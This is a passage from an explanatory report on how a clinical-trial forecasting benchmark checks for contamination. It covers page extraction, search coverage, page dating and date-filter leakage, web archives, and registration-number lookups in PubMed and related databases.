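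The choice of extraction tool involves the same trade-off as the "Similar trials" box. Foley checked whether each tool kept short phrases from the main content and left out phrases from menus and sidebars. Trafilatura kept 69.5% of the phrases it should have kept and 6.6% of those it should have removed. Resiliparse kept 74.5% and 22.8%, respectively. For most purposes, Trafilatura's cleaner text matters more than the content it misses, but a contamination check uses a model to discard irrelevant passages, so Resiliparse may be the better choice. A builder could also run both tools and give the model both versions, but the model would have to process more text and would probably produce more false positives.

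Extraction accuracy can also depend on the page's language. Bournonville, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors*, tested tools on Greek, English, Polish, Russian and Chinese pages. Some performed about equally well in all five languages, while others did much worse outside English. CT Open's rules for reference lists cover some non-English headings, but Wang and colleagues do not report how well the extractor works on Chinese or Spanish pages.

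### Pages the search engine doesn't have

Software can only fetch a page that the search engine returns. Brave's *The best web search APIs for AI in 2026* puts the company's index at over 40 billion pages, but Brave kept it "intentionally smaller than that of Google or Bing", according to the encyclopedia article *Brave Search*. The index may lack a small hospital's newsletter or an old investor page.

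Search engines often give different results for the same query. Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines*, sent 3,537 popular queries to four engines and compared the websites in the top ten results. The overlap between Google and Bing was always under 32%. This may be partly due to ranking, since an older study they review found that the two engines index mostly the same sources but order them differently. If so, collecting 100 results would recover many of the sources missing from the top ten. But another study in their review, of COVID-19 searches, compared the first 50 results and still found an overlap of only about 10%, so collecting more results from one engine may not be enough.

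Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, tested Brave more directly. They ran a GPT-5.4 agent on the same 100 difficult questions with each of three search services. The agent answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, but it answered 44 correctly with at least one of them. A second engine might therefore add much to CT Open's search. However, Selvam and Ghosh ran each service only once, and the agent might also have answered some new questions correctly on a second run with Brave.

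An additional search service helps only if it has a different index. Brave says that many other search providers rely on its index, so a builder could pay for two services and search the same pages twice. A direct test would be more informative than these comparisons. The builder could collect a few hundred press releases known to report trial results, run the usual queries for each trial, and count how many of the releases the searches return.

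### What keyword search adds

Keyword search probably reaches pages that the language models miss. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that search engines built on language models return fewer sources than traditional ones, and that only 38% of the domains they return also appear in traditional results. CT Open's software also tries to fetch every address that Brave returns, whereas a language model picks a few from the list.

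The other gain is a record of the search. CT Open stores the text of the pages it fetches, and a builder who also keeps the queries, URLs and failed downloads can find out why the check missed a result. Brave may not have returned the page, the download may have failed, the extractor may have cut the crucial sentence, or GPT-5 may have misjudged the text, and each fault needs a different fix.

The procedure is only partly repeatable. Anyone can send the same queries again if the builder has saved GPT-5's sentence, but the results will change as Brave's index changes. Repeating the later steps exactly requires the saved pages, which can be difficult to publish. Selvam and Ghosh logged every search and every page their agent opened, but released only code and derived results because of the search providers' policies and the page owners' rights.

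Wang and colleagues do not report how many trials each search caught that the others missed. Their records should already contain most of the answer for keyword search. Any trial that keyword search removes is either a false positive or one that both language models missed, and someone could read the pages to find out which.

The number of trials the keyword search correctly removes helps in judging the whole pipeline. Suppose 1,000 trials reach the search. If it correctly removes 150, the language models missed many contaminated trials, and it would be rash to assume that none remain. If it removes only two, it may not be worth running, but it may also be missing the same trials the language models missed, as can happen with two models that always agree.

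Keyword search runs only on the trials that the language models have not removed, so the existing records cannot show how many contaminated trials it would have missed on its own. To find out, a builder would have to run both searches on the same random sample of trials before removing any, then check by hand every trial on which they disagree.

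## Dating what was found

A page that reports a trial's result contaminates the trial only if the result was on the page before the cutoff date. CT Open's software can't check this directly because it reads each page as it looks on the day of the search, which may be months or years after the cutoff. It has to work out how old the text is.

A press release is fairly easy to date because the company rarely edits it after publishing it. Other pages change for years. Companies add results to their lists of drugs in development, volunteers edit encyclopedia articles about drugs, and some websites copy each new version of a registry record. The builder needs to know when the result first appeared on such a page, but the page usually shows only when it was created or last edited.

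### Nine places to look for a date

Wang and colleagues wrote their own software to date the pages from the keyword and database searches. It has special rules for preprint servers, where it reads the posting date, and for YouTube, where it reads the video's date from data embedded in the page. On all other pages it looks in nine places, in this order of priority:

| Priority | Where the software looks |
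|---|---|
| 1 | JSON-LD, a block of structured facts about the page that many sites include for search engines |
| 2 | Metadata tags in the page's header, such as the Open Graph tags that social networks use for link previews |
| 3 | Publication dates attached to time elements and other parts of the page's code |
| 4 | Places specific to one site, such as the list of details on ScienceDaily |
| 5 | Citation metadata, which academic publishers add for reference tools |
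| 6 | Dates inside the page's scripts |
| 7 | Pieces of text that the code labels as dates, provided they are consistent |
| 8 | The earliest date in any time-related element on the page |
| 9 | Visible text near words such as "Published", "Posted" or "Updated" |

If several of these places yield a date, the software takes the earliest, which Wang and colleagues describe as the conservative choice. It is unclear how this rule fits with the order of priority. If the software always checks all nine places, the order doesn't affect the result, and if it stops at the first place that yields a date, it rarely has several to compare. The difference matters for a page with a correct date of 10 March 2025 in its structured data and a link to a 2019 article in its sidebar. Software that stops early uses the correct date, while software that checks all nine places may use 2019.

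The software then converts the date to a standard form. It accepts more than a dozen formats, including a month and year or a year alone, and rejects years before 1990 or after the current one. Wang and colleagues list numeric formats with the day first, but not the American order with the month first. Their list may be incomplete, but if it is complete, the software would read "02/01/2025" on a US company's page as 2 January instead of 1 February. A report from the day after the Winter 2025 cutoff would then appear to predate it.

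Dates with missing parts cause a similar problem. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) built *BioStudyBench*, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the findings of new biomedical papers. They found that the literature databases they searched could return 1 January 2026 for a paper whose month and day were missing. They therefore check every date a database returns, and after each run they look up every paper again in the Europe PMC and Crossref databases.

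CT Open's cutoffs all fall on the last day of a month, so a date that lacks only the day will nearly always fall on the correct side of the cutoff, whichever day the software fills in. A date that gives only the year is more likely to cause errors. If the software turns "2025" into 1 January 2025, every page with that date falls before the Winter 2025 cutoff of 31 January, even one from November. If such pages appeared evenly over the year, about eleven in twelve would be on the wrong side. Wang and colleagues do not say what the software fills in. A builder could store a bare year as a range and look for a second source whenever the cutoff falls inside it. For a paper, the builder could look up the date it first appeared, which BioStudyBench uses.

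### Dates that are too early or too late

Suppose a company creates a web page about trial X-301 in May 2022, when the trial begins, and adds the result on 14 March 2025. The cutoff is 31 January 2025, and nobody reported the result before March. The software finds the creation date in the structured data and dates the page to 2022. GPT-5 then reads the current text and correctly confirms that it reports the result. The pipeline has combined the date of the first version with the text of the latest one, so it discards the trial even though the result was not public before the cutoff.

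Paleka and colleagues found a web page whose claimed publication date was earlier than an event it mentioned. They searched Google for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September that year. One result had a claimed publication date of 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

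The opposite error can occur when the only date on a page is later than the date it was published. Suppose the company announced the result of X-301 in a press release in November 2024. In June 2025 it moved its website to a new system, which stamped every old press release with the date of the move. The software finds only the June date and discards the page as too recent. If no other page reports the result, the software misses that it was already public. A revised preprint can cause the same error if the software reads the posting date of the latest version instead of the first.

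Taking the earliest date on a page produces fewer misses but more false positives. It catches an old press release if the original date survives anywhere on the page, but it also picks up other early dates, such as the date of an older article in the sidebar or the day the trial began. It doesn't help when the page has no early date.

Even if software rarely misdates a page, it can remove many clean trials, because a single page dated too early is enough to remove a trial. A trial might have 20 pages that report its result, all published after the cutoff, each with a 2% chance of being dated before it. If the errors are independent, the chance of removing the trial is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With three such pages, it is about 6%. Dating errors therefore affect widely reported trials most, as do the other false positives that come from having many pages about a drug.

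### An audit of date filters

The largest study of misdated pages is *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Researchers running retrospective benchmarks often let a forecasting system search the web with a date filter, and El Lahib and colleagues measured how much later information gets past such filters. This is the reverse of the builder's problem, which is to check whether a result was already public before the cutoff.

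Researchers took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and used the day each question opened as its cutoff. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. The researchers ran these queries on Google with the "before:" filter and on DuckDuckGo with the date-range filter, and collected about 100 pages per question from each. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions. In total, they fetched 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo.

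Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged each page. It received the question, the correct answer, the cutoff and the page's text, and scored the page from 0 to 4:

| Score | Later information on the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, or nothing relevant to the question |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help in answering |
| 2 | A weak hint towards the answer |
| 3 | A strong hint, or a decisive answer to part of the question |
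| 4 | The answer itself |

To check the judge, two people labelled 134 pages on the same scale and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge's score matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as one category. Most mismatches were between neighbouring scores, and the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.85 out of 1. For score 4 alone, the judge's F1 score was 0.82. This level of agreement is good enough to show that the problem is widespread, but the exact percentages could be off by several points.

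About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). Because each question had about 100 pages, 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo had at least one page that gave a strong hint or better. Pages revealed the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how such pages affect a forecaster's Brier score, or squared error. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. They again used gpt-oss-120b, this time as the forecaster, on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only the pages that scored 0. With the pages that scored 3 or 4, fewer than five per question on average, its Brier score improved to 0.108.

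The experiment included only questions with a page that gave away the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times. Still, the leak-free pages did not improve the forecasts, so a researcher who saw only the higher score could easily have thought the search tool had found useful evidence when it had found leaked answers.

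Leakage was lower for more recent cutoffs. For questions from 2021 and 2022, 46–48% of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. The share fell to 31–35% for 2023 and about 27% for 2025 (there were no questions from 2024), probably because pages with an older cutoff have had longer to pick up new text. If so, builders who search soon after the cutoff will get fewer misdated pages. CT Open's live challenges should benefit, because the organisers run the check about three months after the cutoff.

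### Which problems affect the search for earlier results

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways later information gets past a date filter, three of which also affect a search for earlier results.

| Mechanism | Example from the audit | Effect on a search for earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Updated pages | A missile database from 2017 that its editors kept current until 2023 | False positive |
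| Related content | A 2016 article beside a headline about a missile launch in December 2023 | False positive, if the sidebar stays in the text |
| Wrong metadata | A page marked as last updated in 2020 whose text mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023 | False positive if the date is too early, miss if it is too late |
| Telling absence | A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that includes no war | None |

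A forecaster can infer from the timeline that no war broke out. Such inferences don't matter when checking whether a trial's result was already public, because a page that never mentions the result can't be an earlier report of it. CT Open's rules for removing sidebars help with related content, which is partly a text extraction problem, but not with updated pages, where the new text is part of the main article.

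The audit can't show how often dating errors lead to misses, because El Lahib and colleagues looked only at pages that passed the filter, and a miss comes from a page the filter wrongly holds back. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) provides some evidence. It records what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026, and only 36.8% of the documents came with a date. One of the services never reports dates, so software that reads the pages would probably find more dates. But a builder who ignores undated pages could lose a large part of what the search found.

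Treating undated pages as published before the cutoff would let in many that were published after it. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the events had happened. The filter of one search service, Exa, let through every result that Exa had not dated, and these made up 61% of the total. For 92% of the questions, the results that passed the filter came close to stating the outcome.

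Of the documents that had a date, 6.7% were dated later than the day Tao and colleagues retrieved them. These were typically previews of sports matches that carried the date of the match. The same error could occur if a website posts a medical conference abstract in January under the date of the meeting in March. A builder can catch some of these cases by recording the day the software fetched each page, because no page can be newer than that.

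Another concern about date filters, according to Paleka and colleagues, is that today's search engines rank old pages using information from after the cutoff. When they searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. In a forecasting test, this ranking gives the system a hint. For a builder searching for earlier results, it is probably an advantage, because it may bring up an old report that is now known to matter.

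### How accurate date extraction is

Wang and colleagues do not report how often their software gets a date right. The closest published test is of htmldate, a free tool by Adrien Barbaresi, who also wrote Trafilatura, the text extractor that CT Open adapted. htmldate follows a similar sequence, trying the tags in the page's header first, then markers elsewhere in the code, and finally the text itself (Barbaresi, 2020). Its fast mode looks for a few precise patterns in the text, while its extensive mode collects every possible date and picks the most plausible.

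The latest results, from June 2026, are in htmldate's *Evaluation* and cover 1,000 pages. They work out to roughly these numbers of pages for htmldate and two of its rivals:

| Tool | Right date | Wrong date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, extensive mode | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast mode | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |

All of these tools leave some pages undated or misdated. The extensive mode dates nearly every page but gets 91 wrong, while goose3 gets fewer than half as many wrong but leaves 414 undated. The extensive mode is probably the better starting point for a contamination check, because a builder can verify a doubtful date against other evidence but may overlook an undated page.

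CT Open's error rate could be higher or lower than these figures. The test includes only pages with a clearly identifiable date, most of them in German, so it leaves out the hardest cases. But it also counts a date as wrong if it is off by a single day, which seldom matters unless the page appeared close to the cutoff. Most importantly, the test measures only whether the tool finds the page's publication date. A tool with a perfect score could still produce the false positive for X-301, where the page is dated correctly but the result appeared three years later.

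The dates search engines show are unreliable. Google describes the date beside a search result as an estimate of when the page was published or significantly updated. Google combines several clues because any one of them can be wrong.

The text of a page can sometimes show whether it was public before the cutoff date. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built a test environment, FABench, in which a language model reviews each page from a live web search before the forecaster sees it. The reviewer isn't given the question or the answer. It removes leftover lists of recommended articles, then judges whether the rest could have been public before the forecast date, and may search the web to check. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. To test its consistency, Wang, Wang and Deng ran it on 3,087 pages with both a low and a high amount of reasoning,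 and the decisions agreed for 95.7% of them. Such filters still let some later facts through. In *OracleProto* (2026), an audit found them in 1.37% of the search results that had passed the filter.

CT Open could add a similar question. GPT-5 already checks whether each page reports the trial's result, and it could also look for signs of when the result first appeared there. If the page about X-301 contains the sentence "In March 2025, the company announced that the trial had met its primary endpoint", the page's creation date is misleading. But recent text about something else doesn't show that the result is recent too. The result may have been on the page since 2023, with the other text added last month.

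### Crawl dates and archived copies

A builder can use a record of when somebody else saw a page instead of relying on the page's own date. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, did this for 17.4 million news articles from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web. Common Crawl's software collected the articles between June 2024 and September 2025, but their declared dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Lu and Zhang therefore used the *crawl timestamp*, the time when the software copied the article. None of the 10,000 articles that their forecasting systems retrieved had a timestamp after the cutoff.

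A crawl timestamp can't be earlier than a page's publication, but it can be years later. In a forecasting test, a late timestamp only hides some old articles from the forecaster. In a search for earlier results, a builder who treats the timestamp as the publication date can miss a result that was public before the cutoff. A copy from before the cutoff that contains the result is proof of contamination, but a copy from after the cutoff doesn't show whether the result was already public.

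Web archives work the same way. The largest is the Wayback Machine, a public collection of old copies of web pages that the nonprofit Internet Archive runs. For X-301, with its cutoff of 31 January 2025, the builder could find any of the following:

| Archived copies of the page | What the builder can conclude |
|---|---|
| A copy from 10 January includes the result | The trial is contaminated |
| A copy from 2 February lacks the result | The page almost certainly did not report it before the cutoff |
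| A copy from 10 January lacks the result, and the next, from 12 March, includes it | Somebody added it between those days, possibly before the cutoff |
| The first copy is from 12 March and includes the result | Nothing about January |
| There are no copies | Nothing |

A missing copy is weak evidence of when a page appeared, because the archive's software may never have visited the page or may have found it long after publication. *Towards identifying Source credibility on Information Leakage in Digital Gadget Market* (2024), a study of blogs that leak product news, notes that this delay can be considerable. Some publishers also block the archive. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, reports that 23 news organisations are doing so to keep AI companies from training on archived articles. The Internet Archive warns that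 such blocks leave gaps in the record.

Several kinds of outside evidence date a page better than one. SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013), in *Carbon Dating The Web*, built a tool that looks up when a page's address was first tweeted and first shortened with the service Bitly, and when an archive first copied the page. It also checks when Google last visited and the modification date that the page's own server reports. On 1,200 pages whose creation dates they had verified by hand, the tool found a date for 75.9%, and 32.8% had the correct one. Leaving out either the archives or the server's date hurt the results most.

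The study of leak blogs uses this tool and takes the earliest date from all its sources. CT Open uses the same rule, but the rule is safer when the dates come from outside sightings of the page. Nobody can tweet or archive a page before it exists, so each sighting gives a latest possible date for the page's creation, and the earliest sighting gives the tightest limit. Dates on the page itself don't set such a limit, and one stray date from a sidebar can make the estimate years too early. A tweet from 2022 shows that the page existed then, but the builder needs a copy of the text from that time to learn whether it already reported the result.

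Some sites keep those copies themselves. Wikipedia stores every version of every article with a timestamp, so a builder can open the last version from before the cutoff and see whether the result is there. Wang, Wang and Deng replace every Wikipedia page with that earlier version and do not need to review it further.

Builders can save time by looking up archived copies for only two kinds of pages: those that would remove a trial and could have changed since the cutoff, and those dated after the cutoff that look like copies of older text, such as a press release about an event from the previous year. Looking up every page would be slow because the Wayback Machine limits how many requests a user can make. *TimeWarp (2026)*, a benchmark for web agents, rejected it as a test environment partly for that reason.

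### Saving pages before the results appear

A *frozen snapshot* is a fixed collection of pages copied before a given date, so the pages in it need no further dating. Wang, Wang and Deng used one with about 20.1 million copies of news pages, all from before their forecast date. *FutureSim (2026)*, a benchmark that replays past news to forecasting agents, uses 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. Its developers chose a snapshot after finding problems with the date filters of search services such as Brave, which CT Open uses.

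*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting (2026)* criticises frozen snapshots because they hold a small, preselected part of the web. These gaps matter more to a benchmark builder than to a forecaster, who can do without some of the evidence, because the builder may be looking for the only early report of a trial. News collections are also unlikely to include many conference posters, investor presentations or patient blogs. A builder could search a snapshot for proof of contamination, but if nothing turned up, they would still need to search the live web before keeping the trial.

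For live challenges, the organisers could save their own copies of web pages. Tao and colleagues search for their questions every two days while the outcomes are still unknown and save every page returned. Whatever a search returns on a given day was public that day, regardless of the date on the page. CT Open could run its keyword searches on the day submissions close, save the pages, and check them for results once the window ends. If a saved page reports a trial's result, the trial is contaminated. If the saved copy lacks the result but the page has it three months later, somebody added it during the window, so the page's creation date doesn't matter.

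Saving search results on the closing day would cost more than the current procedure, because nobody knows on that day which trials will report. The organisers would have to search for the whole pool of about 10,000 trials instead of the 2,000 or so that remain after the first screen. With six searches per trial and five requests per search, each challenge would need about 300,000 requests to Brave. The organisers could save money by leaving out trials that are far from completion, although interim results can appear early. They would still need the later search, because the saved set would be missing any page that Brave had not found by the closing day.

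## Looking up registration numbers in bibliographic databases

For each trial that passes the language models' search, CT Open also looks up the registration number in the research-paper databases PubMed, PubMed Central (PMC), bioRxiv and medRxiv. A ClinicalTrials.gov number, or NCT ID, is the letters NCT followed by eight digits, so software can search for an exact match. Wang and colleagues then apply the same date and GPT-5 checks to every matching paper as to the pages from the keyword search.

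A database returns every record that contains the registration number, whereas a search engine ranks its results and shows only the top ones. Anyone can also repeat the database query later. But the lookup finds a paper only if the database includes it and searches the field where the number appears.

### Where the number can appear

PubMed contains the titles and abstracts of papers but not their full text. A search can find a registration number in the title, the abstract, or a field called Secondary Source ID. The National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, has recorded ClinicalTrials.gov numbers in this field since 2005 and numbers from most other registries since 2014. The query "NCT00000419 [si]" searches only this field.

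Publishers supply some of these numbers, and library staff copy others by hand from the abstract or the full text. In *Results publications are inadequately linked to trial registrations*, Salholz-Hillel, Strech and Carlisle (2022) studied papers from German university trials. Of the papers that gave a ClinicalTrials.gov number in the abstract or the text, only 62% also had it in PubMed's registration number field. Numbers in the abstract were far more likely to reach that field, but whether the number appeared in the body of the paper made no clear difference.

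PMC contains the full text of free-to-read papers, so a search there can also find numbers in the methods section or in the declarations at the end. bioRxiv and medRxiv contain preprints. The registry record also lists publications. ClinicalTrials.gov adds a paper to this list automatically if PubMed's registration-number field contains the trial's number, and the trial's staff can add others.

| Where the link is | Where a builder can find it |
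|---|---|
| Title or abstract | PubMed, or any of the other three databases that has the paper |
| PubMed's Secondary Source ID field | PubMed |
| Body of the paper or its declarations | PMC, if it has the full text, or a preprint server whose search covers full text |
| The registry's list of publications | The registry record |

CT Open's lookup does not include the registry's list, and Wang and colleagues do not say which fields they search in the four databases. The choice of fields matters most for PubMed, where searching only the Secondary Source ID field misses papers that give the registration number in the abstract if nobody copied it into that field. Searching all fields finds these papers.

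Some trials are in both ClinicalTrials.gov and another registry, and a paper may give only the other registry's number. A builder can find a trial's other numbers in its ClinicalTrials.gov record and look those up too. The sponsor's own trial code may appear in an abstract, but the National Library of Medicine does not add such codes to the Secondary Source ID field.

An exact search misses a paper if its registration number was mistyped. Carlisle (2020), in *Non-existent ClinicalTrials.gov identifiers in abstracts indexed by PubMed*, documents numbers that belong to no trial. If the mistyped number belongs to another trial, a search for that trial returns the paper by mistake. Badly garbled numbers seem to be rare in PubMed's own field, where Salholz-Hillel and colleagues found five among 1,296 identifiers, all from the German registry and missing their letters.

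### How many papers a lookup misses

Researchers who study unpublished trials have measured how often papers and registry records link to each other. They start with trials whose papers human searchers have already found, and count how many of those papers a search by registration number would have found.

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 750 trials with journal articles. The registration number was in the abstract of 37% of the articles and in the manuscript of 45%, and the registry linked to 58%. One article can count towards all three shares and the study does not report the overlap, so the maximum share a lookup could find is uncertain. A search of abstracts and manuscripts would find between 45% of the articles, if every article with the number in its abstract also had it in the manuscript, and 82%, if none did. With the registry's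 links included, the range is 58% to 100%.

Salholz-Hillel and colleagues did count the overlaps, for 1,895 German university trials that finished between 2009 and 2017. All of these trials had a full-text article listed in PubMed. Their figures work out as follows:

| Where the article has a link to its trial | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the abstract or PubMed's field | At most 1,000 | At most 53% |
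| In the full text, but not in the abstract or PubMed's field | At least 476 | At least 25% |
| Only in the registry's list of publications | 92 | 5% |
| Nowhere | 327 | 17% |

A PubMed search would therefore have found between 44% and 53% of the articles. The lower figure is the share with the registration number in PubMed's field for it. Searching the full text of every article as well would have found 78%. PMC has only some of the full texts, so a lookup like CT Open's would have found between 44% and 78%. In California, 23% of the articles were not free to read anywhere, and some of the free copies were probably on sites other than PMC.

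The registry's list would have added only 5% because it largely repeats PubMed. ClinicalTrials.gov had created 78% of its links automatically from PubMed's registration-number field. The list is still worth checking, since it takes one request per trial and the links that staff add by hand may lead to papers that never mention the registration number.

CT Open's lookup probably does better than these figures suggest. About a quarter of the German trials were in the German registry, whose numbers appeared in PubMed's field for only 15% of articles, compared with 52% for ClinicalTrials.gov. Authors also became somewhat more likely to give the number over time, and nearly 90% of the trials in CT Open's test sets started in 2020 or later. Most of CT Open's trials are mid- or late-stage drug trials, whereas more than half of the California trials had no phase, a group that includes studies of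 devices and behavioural treatments. Wang and colleagues do not report how many papers their lookup found, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The lookup probably misses a larger share of trials from some sponsors than from others. According to *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*, the share of published trials with a link in ClinicalTrials.gov ranged from 32% at one German university medical centre to 88% at another. A contaminated trial is more likely to go undetected if its sponsor often omits these links.

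### Older measurements

In *A systematic review of the processes used to link clinical trial registrations*, Bashir, Bourgeois and Dunn (2017) reviewed 81 studies that had tried to match trials with papers. They call a link *automatic* if the registration number alone is enough to find it, *inferred* if someone has to search by details such as the investigator's name or the sample size, and *inquired* if someone has to ask the investigators.

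Twelve of the studies started from registry records and reported how they found each paper. In these studies, researchers found papers automatically for a median of 23% of all trials, published or not, and manually for another 17%. The balance varied widely. In a 2009 study of 677 completed trials, registration numbers led to 96 papers, searches by other details to 215, and letters to investigators to four. In studies that started from papers and looked for the registry record, the medians were 49% found automatically and 10% manually. Bashir and colleagues found no sign that the automatic share had grown over time.

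Huser and Cimino compared the two kinds of link in their 2013 study of 8,907 completed trials. PubMed led to a paper for 2,068 trials, and registry links led to one for 647. Only 238 trials had both kinds of link, or 2.7% of the total and about 10% of the 2,477 with either. A search of PubMed alone would have missed the other 409 trials with a registry link. The overlap was small partly because they counted only the registry links that staff had entered, not those that ClinicalTrials.gov had taken from PubMed.

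For a contamination check, the most useful figure is the *negative predictive value*, the share of trials without a linked paper that really have none. *regCOVID*, a project that tracks publications from COVID-19 trials, cites an earlier estimate that this value may be as low as 56%, which would mean that 44% of the trials that looked unpublished had a paper. The estimate comes from trials completed between 2004 and 2008, many of which had been published by the time anyone checked. The value should be much higher in CT Open, because the language models remove many trials with an early paper before the lookup begins.

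Whether such misses are acceptable depends on the purpose of the lookup. *The TrialsTracker* describes software that monitors companies and universities for unpublished trials. The software can also count a published trial as unpublished if the paper omits the registration number. Its developers argue that researchers who leave out the number are responsible for making the result hard to find. That is fair for a tool that holds sponsors to account, but a contaminated trial distorts a benchmark whoever is at fault.

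### Matching papers by their text

Software can help find papers that don't include a registration number by comparing their text with the registry record. It ranks papers by how closely their title, abstract and other details resemble the trial's, and a person then reads the most promising ones. The methods depend on this second step because two trials of the same drug in the same disease can have very similar abstracts. *Predicting Publication of Clinical Trials Using Structured and Unstructured Data* describes these semi-automatic methods as a valuable way to find trials' papers.

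In CT Open, GPT-5 can already match a document to a trial without a registration number. A builder could rank PubMed's papers for each trial and send the top 20 to GPT-5. For 2,000 trials, that would take at most 40,000 comparisons. The method would still miss papers ranked below the top 20, but it would no longer depend on authors having printed the number.

Not all newer tools work this way. *CLINICALTRIALSHUB* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to extract details from papers, but its search merges a paper with a registry record only if the two refer to each other. Of the 138,279 open-access papers that Park, Liu and colleagues found with PubMed's strict filter for trials, 35,671 (26%) had a link to ClinicalTrials.gov. They treat the rest as unregistered trials. Many probably are unregistered or in other registries, but the German and California figures suggest that some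 are registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and their papers lack the link.

Text matching can also repair incomplete references in a registry. In *Linking Clinical Trials and Publications*, Darms, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025) found that 5,196 of 10,621 publication entries from the German registry had neither a link nor an uploaded document. Pattern matching recovered a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a paper, from 896 of these. Comparing titles and first authors with the Crossref database yielded another 568. To limit false matches, Darms and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they have not finished measuring how many of the matches are correct.

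### Papers that mention the number without the result

A paper that includes a trial's registration number may not report that trial's result. When the National Library of Medicine announced the Secondary Source ID field for trial numbers, it said it would add every ClinicalTrials.gov number an article mentions, whatever the reason. *Use as Directed?* (2025), a comparison of tools that check papers for good research practice, found that 71 of the 137 ClinicalTrials.gov numbers in the papers it examined referred to studies other than the paper's own.

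Several kinds of paper can come back from a lookup:

| Paper | Is it about this trial? | Does it report the trial's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, published before or during the trial | Yes | No |
| Description of the patients at the start | Yes | No |
| Secondary analysis, such as results for one age group | Yes | Often, at least in part |
| Review of several trials | Partly | Sometimes |
| Report of another trial that mentions this one as still running | No | No |

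A paper found by the search and dated before the cutoff may be a trial's protocol rather than its results. Treating every such paper as an earlier result would exclude any trial with a protocol published before the cutoff. This would disproportionately remove large trials, which are the most likely to have published protocols. CT Open avoids this by having GPT-5 also check whether each paper reports results.

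Filtering the papers by type in the database would take less work but could remove real earlier results. For example, a secondary analysis showing that the drug worked in patients over 65 would count as an earlier result, but PubMed might not label the paper as a randomised trial. Salholz-Hillel and colleagues describe PubMed's filters for clinical trials as inaccurate.

Lookups designed for other purposes often accept only certain types of paper. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of trial abstracts, started from 9,338 completed US trials with results. It searched PubMed for each trial's registration number in the title, the abstract and the Secondary Source ID field, but accepted only papers labelled as randomised controlled trials. The search found papers for 3,066 trials. If a trial had several papers, the dataset kept the most recent, which suits a collection of final results, but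 a contamination check needs the earliest paper with any result.

The registry's list of publications also contains many irrelevant papers. *Evaluating the discoverability of supporting research materials in ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 206 records of US-funded COVID-19 studies. The records had 479 links to publications, only 66 of which led to results. Of the 80 records with links, 37 had none that led to results.

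ClinicalTrials.gov lets staff label a paper as "background" or "results". *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* reports that these labels were 95% precise in a sample checked by hand. But links that come automatically from PubMed are labelled "derived", which does not show whether the paper reports results. A builder who read only the papers labelled "results" would skip most of the links.

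The position of a registration number in a paper is another clue to whose trial it identifies. A number in the abstract or in a statement headed "Trial registration" usually belongs to the paper's own trial, while one in the discussion is more likely to belong to somebody else's. *Distribution of trial registry numbers within full-text PubMed Central* is a dataset that records the section where each number appears, so a builder could use it to test this rule. The rule would help a builder decide which papers to read first, but it is too uncertain to justify discarding papers unread.

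### Results outside the databases

Even a perfect lookup misses results published outside the databases. For example, it would have missed the press release that gave the result of Clarity AD, the lecanemab trial, two months before the journal article.

The reviewers in the California study found results for 919 trials, but journal articles for only 750 of them. Another 36 had only a conference abstract or poster, and the remaining 133 had results only in the registry. A search limited to journal articles would therefore have missed 18% of the trials with results. That figure understates the problem for a contamination check, because the reviewers did not look for press releases and waited at least five years for articles to appear. Soon after a trial ends, a larger share of the known results will be outside the journals.

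PubMed lists few conference abstracts. Subscription databases help fill this gap. The best known, Elsevier's Embase, includes many conference abstracts and covers journals that PubMed lacks. Medical reporting guidelines ask authors to give the registration number in conference abstracts, but a builder should also search Embase by drug and trial name in case the number is missing.

Wang and colleagues used Embase only to check the trials that had already passed. A builder with a subscription could instead add it to the main search as a fifth database. This would probably catch more early results, but the builder could then no longer use Embase as an independent check on the benchmark.

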